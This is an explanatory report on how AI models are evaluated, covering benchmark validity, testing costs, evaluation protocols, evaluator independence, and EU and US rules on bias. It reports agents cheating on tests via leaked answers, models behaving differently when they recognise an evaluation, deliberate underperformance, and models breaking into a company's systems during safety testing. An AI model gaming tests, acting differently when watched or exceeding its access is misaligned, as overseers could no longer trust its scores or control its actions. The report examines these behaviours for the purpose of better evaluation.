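Agents are harder to test in this respect than chatbots because they can run code and search the internet, which NIST says gives them many unintended ways to pass. Evaluators can read the records, but long tasks produce long records, and NIST warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour. If 0.3% of records contain cheating, someone who reads 100 at random has only a 26% chance of finding any. CAISI used an AI tool to search its records, and reports the shares as minimums because the tool may have missed some cases.

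Whether an action counts as cheating depends on what the test is for. A programmer who finds a bug fix in a newer version of the software saves her employer time, but if a model does the same during a test of whether it can write the fix itself, the test no longer measures that ability.

An agent that finds a leaked answer might also have succeeded without it. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card*, a technical report on the model, describes 11 unintended solutions in the model's results on BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure information online. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 problems, the model still solved eight, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

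### When a model recognises a test

Anthropic's note on that correction links to an article about the model's awareness of being evaluated. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models increasingly learn when someone is evaluating them. Evaluators then have to work out how a model that recognizes a test would behave outside one.

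The effect on a score is easy to calculate, though the numbers here are invented. Let *r* be the share of test cases that the model recognises, *a* its rate of bad behaviour in those cases, and *b* its rate in the others. The test measures

*ra + (1 − r)b*,

but if the model rarely mistakes real use for a test, users will experience a rate close to *b*. Suppose the model misbehaves in 0.1% of the cases it recognises and in 2% of the others. If it recognises 60% of the test, the measured rate is 0.86%, less than half the rate in use.

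Suppose the next model behaves the same way but recognises 95% of the test. Its measured rate is about 0.2%, so it appears four times as safe although nothing has changed for users. Running the test more often wouldn't correct this error.

Tests of conduct, such as honesty or social bias, are most exposed to this problem, because a model that recognises the test may also know which behaviour will look good. Recognising a difficult mathematics problem as a test item doesn't give the model a proof. But ability scores can still be too low. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that people can make models underperform on tests deliberately.

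Evaluators rarely know *r*. They can count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In the hiring experiments, Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations likewise never mentioned race or sex, even when changing the applicant's race or sex had changed its decision.

### The rewards for a high score

Developers use benchmark scores to sell their products, and they usually decide which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' responses and vote for the better one. It reported that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. It counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. The site's operators replied that their policy on private testing was public and that every developer could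 test models this way.

Even if every company had equal access to private testing, choosing the version with the highest score would still inflate the result. If a company tests 27 equally good versions and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will on average be about 4 points too high. Scoring the chosen version again with new votes would remove this error, but not any advantage the company gained by using the private tests to learn what voters like.

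A developer can also choose a favourable set-up. ARC-AGI-3 puts models in unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules they must work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With software that also preserves the model's earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9%, the figure that leads OpenAI's announcement. Both results may be correct, and a customer who uses the second set-up may get the better performance. But a buyer who compares that 99.9% with a rival's score under the standard software will mistake a difference in software for a difference between models.

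The same difficulty arose when FrontierMath was new. In November 2024 the available models scored only 2%, and a month later OpenAI announced 25.2% for its o3 model, as TIME reported. Epoch AI did not help run OpenAI's test, and its own results differed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different set of problems.

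Companies publish some results in which a rival scores higher. Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2 shows Gemini 4 Carbon ahead on a test of business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%. But the table is missing some rivals' scores, and on one cybersecurity test each company's scores come from different tasks. This is disclosed in a footnote, and readers who miss it will compare the scores as if the tasks were the same.

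Researchers may get more credit for producing a new test than for checking an old one, which would help explain why new tests are plentiful but often lack evidence of validity. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey in which 46% of the relevant AI safety benchmarks appeared in 2023, and 15 more benchmarks appeared in the first two months of 2024. They also observe that papers proposing a new benchmark seldom question the assumptions behind benchmarking. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports from major developers, and Bean and colleagues found that only about half of benchmark papers give evidence of validity. These findings do not prove that researchers get more credit for new tests.

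### What it costs to test an agent

A run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000 with the standard software and $19,000 with the alternative. FrontierMath Erdős, a newer test with 68 unsolved mathematical problems, allows a model $300 per problem, so one attempt at the whole test costs roughly $20,000, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Rabanser and colleagues ran their agents five times on every task to measure consistency. Five runs of FrontierMath Erdős would cost about $100,000 for each model.

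Testing whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests takes many models as well as many runs. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on advanced chips to compare 53 models on 56 benchmarks, most of which require only short answers. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, that is about $3,000. Running 53 models on a single agent benchmark at $20,000 each would cost over $1 million, although weaker models may use less of the budget. Few university groups could afford to compare even two agent benchmarks this way, so the tests closest to real work are the hardest to validate.

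Some tests need expensive materials or human labour. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 for each of 550 projects, or about $22,500 in total, not counting the work of cleaning the files and grading agents' work by hand. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that a client wanted a harder security test based on unpublished weaknesses. One such weakness can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the company would have to bid against governments that want them for attacks.

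Funding doesn't always give evaluators enough time or access. Some evaluators told Axios that they used to have weeks to study a model before its release and now get days. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Chan says these problems arise because companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. These accounts come from a few people in the industry, and Axios gives no figures for how common such short test periods are.

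Testing just before release may also come too late. A week before the article, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a badly behaved model can do harm during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want to start testing during training, which would mean testing several versions of each model.

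### Fallen behind, or moved on?

Much of this record also fits the more favourable view that evaluators have kept up by changing what they measure. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation of a valid benchmark can mean that models have solved the task. In that case, the benchmark has served its purpose even though it no longer separates the leading models, and evaluators can move on to a harder one.

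Mathematicians have been quick to produce new tests. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Erdős on 1 September 2026, the same month that GPT-6 Astra saturated FrontierMath Tier 4. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 of Paul Erdős's problems that were still unsolved in August and that Bloom considered important and difficult. No model trained before then could have learned the solutions, because none existed. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so the test doesn't need human graders. If someone publishes a solution later, Epoch AI can leave that problem out when it compares newer models.

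GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and four other models solved none. This leaves plenty of room for better models to score higher, but the score depends on the test's rules. In further attempts with larger budgets and different software, Astra solved three more problems, and the total cost of all attempts exceeded $220,000. It settled one problem in all six attempts and another in only one of three, so a single run can miss problems a model is able to solve. Writing in Lean is also a large task. A proof by an OpenAI model that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose later needed 1.2 million lines of Lean.

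The Remote Labor Index also supports the favourable reading. It keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, and in November 2026 it still separated the leading models, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. Anyone tracking agents' progress at freelance work could follow the rise from 2.5% on a single scale. Hurricane forecasts can be tested on each new storm, so nobody has to write new test material.

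These examples are good evidence that evaluators can still track progress in ability, at least where they can recognise a correct result, but weaker evidence that validation has kept pace. When Epoch AI announced the Erdős test, it had used AI to translate 18 of the 68 problem statements into Lean and was still looking for experts to review them. The faults in Tier 4 took most of a year to correct, and a new test could be nearly saturated before anyone has checked it as thoroughly.

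Harder problems also do little to help measure reliability and bias. A company that wants to know whether its agent handles the same refund correctly every time has to repeat the task, which costs more as agents take on longer work. No program can check answers about social bias the way Lean checks a proof. Evaluators who write new questions about stereotypes also have to find out whether people agree on the right answers, and faster models don't shorten that work.

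## Expert consensus: shared protocols for running and reporting evaluations

Two evaluators can give the same model the same benchmark and get different scores because one wrote a better prompt or used a stricter grader. Government institutes, companies and evaluation groups have therefore begun to publish advice on how to make and report these choices.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the Seoul meeting that coincided with the guidance's completion. The network wrote the guidance for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organisations have built. It covers automated tests, in which a program or an AI model grades the answers, because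 new evaluators will probably start with these.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a textbook publisher wants a chatbot that answers students' science questions, and hires an evaluator to compare two models. (The publisher and its numbers are invented, but the steps are the network's.)

The evaluator first writes down the purpose of the test, because later decisions depend on it. The publisher wants to know which model would answer more students' questions correctly. If the publisher were worried about students misusing chemistry, she would need different tests. She then defines the construct, for example as the accuracy of short written answers to first-year university questions in physics, chemistry and biology. She also lists what this leaves out, such as questions with diagrams. She scores the three subjects separately so that a high mark in physics doesn't hide a low one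 in chemistry.

Next, for each public benchmark she considers, she records what its makers say it measures, looks for evidence that they are right, and reads some of the items herself. A multiple-choice benchmark may not suit her purpose, because students will type their questions without offering four possible answers. She also rejects benchmarks that are too easy or too hard to separate the two models, and considers whether the answers may have leaked into training data. Suppose she settles on a benchmark with 600 written questions.

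She divides these into three sets that don't overlap. She tries things out by hand on an exploratory set of two to five items, then compares prompts and settings on a tuning set, usually 70 to 80% of the items. She doesn't look at the evaluation set, the remaining 20 to 30%, until she has settled everything else. The network calls tuning on the items used for the final score "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". It inflates the published score, just as picking the best of many private versions of a model does.

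The split makes the result less precise. If she explores with 5 items, tunes on 445 and keeps 150, a model that scores 80% has a standard error of

*√(0.8 × 0.2 / 150) = 3.3 percentage points*,

twice what all 600 items would give. The network adds in a footnote that its percentages are only a rule of thumb, and that the number of items in the tuning set usually matters more than the share. She could tune on 100 items and keep 495, which would bring the standard error down to 1.8 points. For a comparison of two similar models, that is probably the better choice.

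### Fixing the settings and running the test

Evaluators call this tuning "capability elicitation" because it brings out abilities that a model may not show with a careless prompt. To keep comparisons fair, the network separates how models produce answers from how evaluators mark them. Marking should be the same for every model, but prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. The publisher will use whichever prompt works best with the model it buys, so the evaluator tunes each model separately. A model that gets a week of tuning has an advantage over one that gets an afternoon, so she also records every setting she tried and why she dropped the ones she didn't use.

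She then fixes the temperature, the effort setting and the company that serves the model. The company matters because several may offer the same model, and some reduce how much text it can take in or store its parameters less precisely to save memory. To catch a weakened version, the network suggests checking that results on the exploratory set roughly match published scores. But that set has only five items, so it can reveal only a large fault. A model whose accuracy had fallen from 80% to 60% would still get at least four out of five right about a third of the time. The tuning set would give a much better check.

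Before paying for the full test, the evaluator runs a small one to find bugs. She then puts each question to each model several times and reports how she combined the attempts, since the average of five attempts and the best of five measure different things.

No simple program can mark written explanations, so she uses a model grader with detailed marking instructions. The network asks evaluators to decide whether to automate as a separate step, because automation can push them towards testing what is easy to score automatically. Here, she might be tempted to keep questions about definitions and drop "why" questions, which students may ask more often. To check the grader, people mark a representative sample of the same answers. She can then use prediction-powered inference to correct the scores.

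An evaluator keeps every question, answer and verdict, along with the exact model version and settings, and labels each run as debugging, tuning or final. She also reads the records, starting with failures and strange results. For example, a model may have refused harmless questions about explosives or found the benchmark's answers online. If there are too many records to read, she can use another model to search them, after comparing its findings with human labels on a sample. If a model's output mentions the test, she reports this with the score.

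Finally, she reports the scores with standard errors or confidence intervals. NIST's report AI 800-3 gives the statistics for this in much more detail.

The network's glossary also describes preregistration as best practice. Evaluators who preregister write, review and approve their experiments and a draft of the report before they start work on the model. The steps themselves, however, only have evaluators state in advance what they are evaluating for. Preregistration would protect the publisher more, because the evaluator couldn't decide after seeing the results that physics mattered more than chemistry.

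### What the guidance leaves out

*Best Practice* doesn't cover how to write a new benchmark or interpret results. If one model scores 84% and the other 80%, the evaluator still has to argue that the test items resemble the publisher's questions and that the four-point difference is worth paying for. Her notes on the purpose and the construct will help, but the network doesn't explain how much evidence she needs.

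It also excludes agents, red teaming, trials with people, and tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way). These exclusions cover much of what people want to know about system reliability and social bias.

The network recommends repeated trials mainly to make scores more certain, whereas Rabanser and colleagues treat the variation between attempts as a result in itself. An evaluator who asks every question five times already has the data and could also report consistency with almost no extra work. The network refers people evaluating agents to Rabanser and colleagues' work, and UK AISI reports that members will give agents particular attention in their next guidance.

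Social bias gets even less attention. A model's preference for men's CVs is a propensity, so tests for it are outside the guidance's scope. The guidance mentions hiring software only to point out that an employer may care more about not missing strong candidates or about filtering out weak ones. It doesn't address whether the software treats men and women alike. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) raises a similar concern that outside assessment in general could neglect the harms that most affect people if governments design it badly.

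Evaluators could use many of the same steps in a bias test, including the written definition, the separate item sets and the checks on the grader. The main exception is elicitation, which means tuning a prompt until the model does its best. This is reasonable in a physics test, but a model that treats everyone alike with a tuned prompt may behave differently with the prompt an employer uses, as in the experiments by Karvonen and Marks.

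Members of the network have published separate advice on some of these gaps. Singapore's institute covers testing whole systems instead of models alone, which is closer to what an employer or a publisher needs. France's institute advises evaluators with little money to ask first which results would change a decision, and to begin with cheap tests that show whether there is anything to investigate. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, except about material that could help someone misuse a model or contaminate a test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, its post published by ISED, says good reporting is necessary for informed decisions and oversight.

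### NIST's drafts and Anthropic's advice

The network built on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, and often refers readers to it. CAISI, the NIST centre, released the initial public draft in January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the document also covers automated benchmark tests, but it includes agents and has a section on analysing and reporting results. *Best Practice*, published in July, still cites the January draft.

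CAISI asked commenters which of its practices are established and which are only emerging. This was a sensible question, because calling a new practice "best" can make it sound well tested. CAISI doesn't plan to publish the comments, so outsiders will find it hard to judge how it responds to criticism. It expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

In August 2026 NIST released a second draft, AI 200-2, which takes a different approach. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own assessments. NIST calls such an assessment a TEVV-Athlon, after the initials of "test, evaluation, verification and validation". AI systems go through a set of events, as athletes do in a decathlon, and each event produces data about something the organisation wants to measure. The method applies to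 older statistical software as well as to language models and agents, so an employer could use it to design a bias test for a program that ranks applicants. But employers that choose different events can't compare their scores. The comment period closed on 6 October.

The AI company Anthropic has also published advice on testing propensities. Its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. It covers both harmful requests and risky requests from people with harmless aims, such as someone asking for the right dose of a drug. The evaluator has to decide whether the model did the right thing with each request, which is harder than marking a physics answer because refusing to discuss doses can also leave someone worse off.

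Anthropic admits that when it calls a model safer than the one before, it means the model scored better on tests that people designed. Its engineers have seen many such tests go wrong, so their advice is useful, but the company also benefits when its models pass. Abdu and Jacobs, in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, point out that AI companies also help design and market the evaluations, which shifts power in policymaking as governments come to rely on them.

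| Document | Who issued it | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Best Practice* | Nine countries and the European Union | Completed July 2026 | Automated tests of language models with existing benchmarks |
| AI 800-2 | CAISI, at NIST | Draft, January 2026 | Automated benchmark tests of language models and agents, including analysis and reporting |
| AI 200-2 | NIST | Draft, August 2026 | A method for designing tests of many kinds of AI system |
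| *Building strong safety evaluations* | Anthropic | Company advice, November 2026 | Designing, running and reporting tests of harmful behaviour |

None of these is a standard in the strict sense, and evaluators can ignore them unless a law or a contract requires otherwise.

### How to tell whether a protocol works

Some of the individual steps have good evidence behind them. Arawjo's essay experiment supports checking the grader, and CAISI's search for cheating supports reading the records. But *Best Practice* reports no comparison between evaluations that followed its advice and those that didn't. Agreement among ten members is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the members read the same research and have worked on these questions together.

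A more direct check is for several institutes to test the same model from the same written protocol without consulting one another. If they use the same items, their scores should differ only because the model's answers vary. Suppose two institutes each ask the same 150 questions three times, and the variance of a single answer averages 0.08. The standard error of the gap between their scores is

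*√(2 × 0.08 / (150 × 3)) = 1.9 percentage points*,

so a gap of more than 3.7 points would suggest that they did something differently. If each institute had drawn its own 150 questions from a larger pool, gaps of up to about 7.4 points could easily be luck (for a model that scores 80%). Sharing the items therefore makes the check about twice as sensitive.

When two institutes' results differ by too much, full logs help them find the cause. One institute can mark the other's saved answers with its own grader, which separates differences in marking from differences in the answers. If marking isn't the cause, they can compare prompts, providers and effort settings, and change them one at a time. Each cause they find points to something the protocol should have specified.

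Close agreement between the institutes' results would show that the measurements are reliable, but not that they are valid, because any error built into the protocol, such as a grader that favours long answers, would affect every institute's results.

### Who should run the test

Evaluators also need to be free to report bad results, which a protocol can't guarantee. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems for others, published conditions for this as AEF-1. *Governance*, a page by Transluce, the non-profit that founded and chairs the forum, describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. Its conditions include that the company under test has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator discloses potential conflicts of interest.

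In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman says these conditions are full of loopholes. AEF-1's checklist asks whether anyone works for the company or a direct competitor while working on the evaluation. He objects that this misses people who have recently left the company or finished consulting for it, and people who hope to get a job there. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

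A member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic was talking to the company about a job, and METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. A researcher who had left OpenAI worked on a METR report evaluating the company, and the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his earlier job. Someone else consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report on tests of an OpenAI model.

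These cases show gaps in the checklist, but they don't show that anyone softened a finding. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures about the job talks, so METR appears to have told readers more than that question required. A question about the past four years would be easy to add. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts arguably already covers recent jobs and pending offers, but a checklist is useful because it makes people think of things they might overlook or prefer not to mention.

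Bak-Coleman makes a similar point about evaluators' ties to competitors of the company they are evaluating. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose shares that a competitor owns in them, but it doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Anthropic invested in the evaluation company Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. He acknowledges that the announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists apply a stricter rule when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

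Bak-Coleman (2026), *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, also raises a wider objection, harder to fix with a better form, about the money and careers that connect the forum's twelve members with AI companies. Billionaires invest in the companies and fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil companies had the same ties to the evaluators of their environmental record. He exempts a few members, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, from this criticism.

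Such ties are common partly because the work requires expertise that few people get outside the industry. A rule that excluded everyone with a past connection might leave only evaluators who lack that expertise. METR's own test seems more practical. Staff imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman accepts that test but thinks many members would fail it if it covered their funding as well as individual employees.

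### Inside the company

In September 2026, leaders of AI companies backed embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for companies to admit several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.

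On the day the letter came out, Anthropic announced that it would work with Accenture, a large consulting firm that helps businesses and governments use AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Whether Accenture meets the letter's conditions depends on what other business the two companies do together. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that there is no settled way to fund them.

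In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access as well. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promises that METR will publish the results of its assessments and sets out its own conditions, including that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

An earlier review shows why the terms matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could veto their review or delete any part of it. Anthropic deleted nothing, and the reviewers made small changes after hearing its comments but kept all their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but if companies can veto reviews, readers see only the ones that companies allowed, just as New Yorkers see only the hiring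 audits that employers chose to publish. METR expects different terms in future.

Even without the veto, evaluators would face pressure because they would depend on the company for future access. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this dependence.

Better access doesn't guarantee better evidence, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator could spend months inside a company, read thousands of documents and still publish only a general impression that its staff take safety seriously. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that the company state its safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them and report publicly. For example, a company might claim that its monitoring catches at least 95% of attempts by a model to disable a safeguard. Evaluators could stage 200 varied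 attempts and count how many the monitoring missed. If it missed 30, or 15%, that would be strong evidence against the claim, however open the company had been.

Such claims also need evaluators whom the company can't easily replace with friendlier ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on assessors they picked. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Evaluators paid by that body could publish an unfavorable result without losing a client, though they would still need the company to give them access.

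## Formal standards and legal requirements for reliability and bias

In the European Union, a standard can gain legal force under the AI Act, published in July 2024, whereas protocols are voluntary. The Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to address bias and to make their systems accurate and robust, but the standard on bias is still a draft. In the United States, federal rules on "unbiased" AI mainly concern political slant in language models that the government buys.

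### How a standard gains legal force

Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or is used for certain sensitive tasks, such as screening job applicants. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to examine their data for possible biases and take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate them, as Davis and Schmidt explain in *Standardised bias?* (2025). Article 10 doesn't specify which measure of bias to use or how large a gap between groups is too large.

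EU lawmakers have left this kind of detail to standards since 1985. In a reply to the EU's Ombudsman in February 2026, the European Commission described how the process works for AI. Together with the committee's own rules, it comes to six steps:

1. The Commission requests a standard from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies.
2. Their joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, writes a draft.
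3. Commission staff check the draft against the Act.
4. The national bodies vote and comment on it during a public enquiry, which lasts 12 weeks.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, usually after a second vote.
6. The Commission assesses the final text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

The last step gives the standard its legal effect, called a presumption of conformity. If a developer follows a cited standard, the authorities presume that its system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* limits this presumption to the requirements that the standard covers, so following a bias standard would not create a presumption that the system meets the cybersecurity requirements. A developer may instead show compliance in another way.

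Under the Commission's checklist for the final assessment, tests in a standard should be reproducible and appropriate for showing objectively that a system meets the law. Whether a test is appropriate is a question of validity, and it is much harder to check than reproducibility.

### Where the standards stood in December 2026

CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU then postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for sensitive tasks, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

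Only one of the requested standards had been published by October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a developer organises its work to comply with the Act. Its last steps took months. The public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The draft won the support of too few countries and too little of the population-weighted vote to pass, and it drew 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards office, already listed the standard as published in July, while European Parliament Research gives October.

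The bias standard is numbered prEN 18283, where "pr" marks a draft. In February 2026 the committee hoped to send it to the Commission by 15 June, before the enquiry. DIN, the German standards body, now lists a draft dated November 2026 (*Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, 2026). DIN doesn't give enquiry dates, but an enquiry has probably begun or is about to begin. When the risk management draft reached the same stage in May, its cover stated that CEN's members had received it for enquiry (CEN and CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

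If the enquiry on bias opened in November, it will close by about the end of February 2027. The quality management standard took another six to nine months after its enquiry closed. At that pace, the bias standard would come out between the summer and November of 2027, and the Commission would still have to assess and cite it before the rules for hiring software apply on 2 December. A successful first vote would save time. Otherwise, developers may have to build and test their systems before they know which bias tests will be legally recognised.

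### What the bias standard covers

DIN's summary describes concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. They apply to bias in any data used to build or assess a system, including training and test sets, and to bias from the algorithm itself, such as bias caused by how its designers built it.

The draft covers bias that the developer and the organisation using the system don't want, according to their own specification of the system and in the context of the AI Act. Some such limit is necessary, because hiring software is supposed to treat qualified and unqualified people differently. But it makes the specification very important. The hospital software that favoured white patients met its specification, which was to predict costs. If the specification had been to predict illness, the same results would have been an obvious fault. The reference to the AI Act should stop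 a company from specifying unlawful discrimination, but a badly chosen target is easier to miss.

A companion draft, prEN 18284, defines ways to measure whether datasets are representative, relevant, complete and correct. An auditor could use it to find that a set of CVs contains too few women over 50, then use the bias standard to examine how the software treats these women.

Progress on reliability is harder to follow. In February 2026, a draft numbered 18229-2 covered accuracy and robustness. By July, Portail Qualité listed a draft on transparency under that number. None of the major European projects it listed had accuracy and robustness in its title, although one covers how to evaluate the accuracy of computer vision systems.

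### International standards: methods without pass marks

Two international bodies, ISO and IEC, publish their own documents on AI through a joint committee. CEN and CENELEC can adopt these, and have already adopted two on bias. These are some of the main ones:

| Document | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Published 2022 | Vocabulary for AI in general |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Published 2021 | Methods for measuring bias |
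| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Published 2024 | Methods for treating unwanted bias |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Partly published; Part 3 at final ballot in April 2026 | Methods for assessing how robust neural networks are |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | In development, July 2026 | Methods for testing AI |

None of the titles or published scopes mentions a pass mark. TR 24027 is a technical report, which contains information but no requirements. According to CEN and CENELEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023), it describes ways to measure bias at every stage from collecting data to using the system. A bank could use such methods to compare how often its software rejects men and women who would have repaid a loan, but it would still have to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

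TS 12791 covers what to do about a gap. Developers can rebalance the training data, change how the model learns, or adjust its decisions afterwards. The document is limited to classification, in which a system sorts cases into categories, and regression, in which it predicts a number. It therefore suits a program that scores loan applicants better than a chatbot that writes job references. Davis and Schmidt point out that it is a technical specification, not a full standard, and that it does not address the hardest question, which is what counts as bias.

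Part 3 of the robustness series gives a methodology for using statistics. To take an invented example, suppose a network that reads road signs makes no mistakes on 300 signs, chosen at random and altered to look rainy or dirty. Its true error rate on such signs could still be as high as about 1%, because

*0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05*,

so a network with that error rate would have a 5% chance of getting all 300 right. Statistics can supply the bound of 1%, but someone else has to decide whether it is low enough for a car.

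More specific documents are planned. According to ETUC's February newsletter, the committee had approved a project to define methods for testing large language models and criteria for judging their performance. National bodies were voting on whether to start other projects, including one on bias in healthcare AI and one on checking whether an AI system gives correct results.

The EU can't always adopt ISO and IEC standards unchanged. The Commission considered using their management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the AI Act's quality management rules but decided it was unsuitable, partly because "risk" means something fundamentally different in the two texts. The same could happen with "bias", since lawyers in Europe start from EU discrimination rules, while an international committee has to find wording that countries with very different laws will accept.

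### What general-purpose models must show

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. By October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any standards for these models. Instead it refers developers to a Code of Practice, which they can choose to sign. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission presents the Code as comparable to harmonised standards, but that only harmonised standards can give a presumption of conformity.

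The Code's chapter on safety and security, published in July 2025, applies to the most capable models. Developers that sign it agree to evaluate these models rigorously, which requires three things:

- Internal validity means that the result is sound within the test itself. A score fails here if the answers leaked into the training data or the grader marked correct answers wrong.
- External validity means that the result also holds outside the test.
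- Reproducibility means that someone else can get the same result from the same data, code and conditions.

Suppose a developer gives its model multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods to find out whether it would help untrained people make a dangerous virus. If the answers are new, the marking is perfect and another laboratory gets exactly the same score, the test has internal validity and is reproducible. But in the trial with novices, models that do well on such questions made no significant difference to the main result. Without evidence connecting the score to what people can do with the model, the test lacks external validity.

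These terms correspond closely to what researchers look for in a good test. But the Code sets no minimum figure for any of them, so a developer and the EU's AI Office could disagree about whether an evaluation is good enough. The chapter is also mainly about severe risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI, so a developer could follow it closely and still know little about how its model ranks job applicants.

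### "Unbiased" AI and outside audits in the United States

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first is truth-seeking: a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality: it shouldn't slant its answers towards what the order calls ideological dogmas. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026.

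"Bias" in the order is therefore narrower than social bias in general. A model could satisfy a buyer checking for political slant and still give lower salary estimates for women. The two sets of rules could also conflict if a developer adjusts a model to treat groups more equally and an American official regards the adjustment as ideological.

The budget office's guidance relies heavily on information from the seller, such as documents describing the model and its acceptable uses, and sets no common test with a pass mark. Evaluators therefore have to decide much for themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, define political neutrality differently. To compare two sellers' models, an agency would need to give both the same questions and use the same grader, preferably after checking the grader's scores against the judgments of people from both political parties.

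New York City already requires outside audits of hiring software, but state governments have recently paid more attention to the most capable models. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but it does not require an audit. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that by October 2026 California and dozens of countries wanted to make audits mandatory, though lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do. New York City's experience has shown that requiring an audit achieves little unless the law also specifies what the auditor must measure and who may see the results.

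### Should a technical committee settle questions of discrimination?

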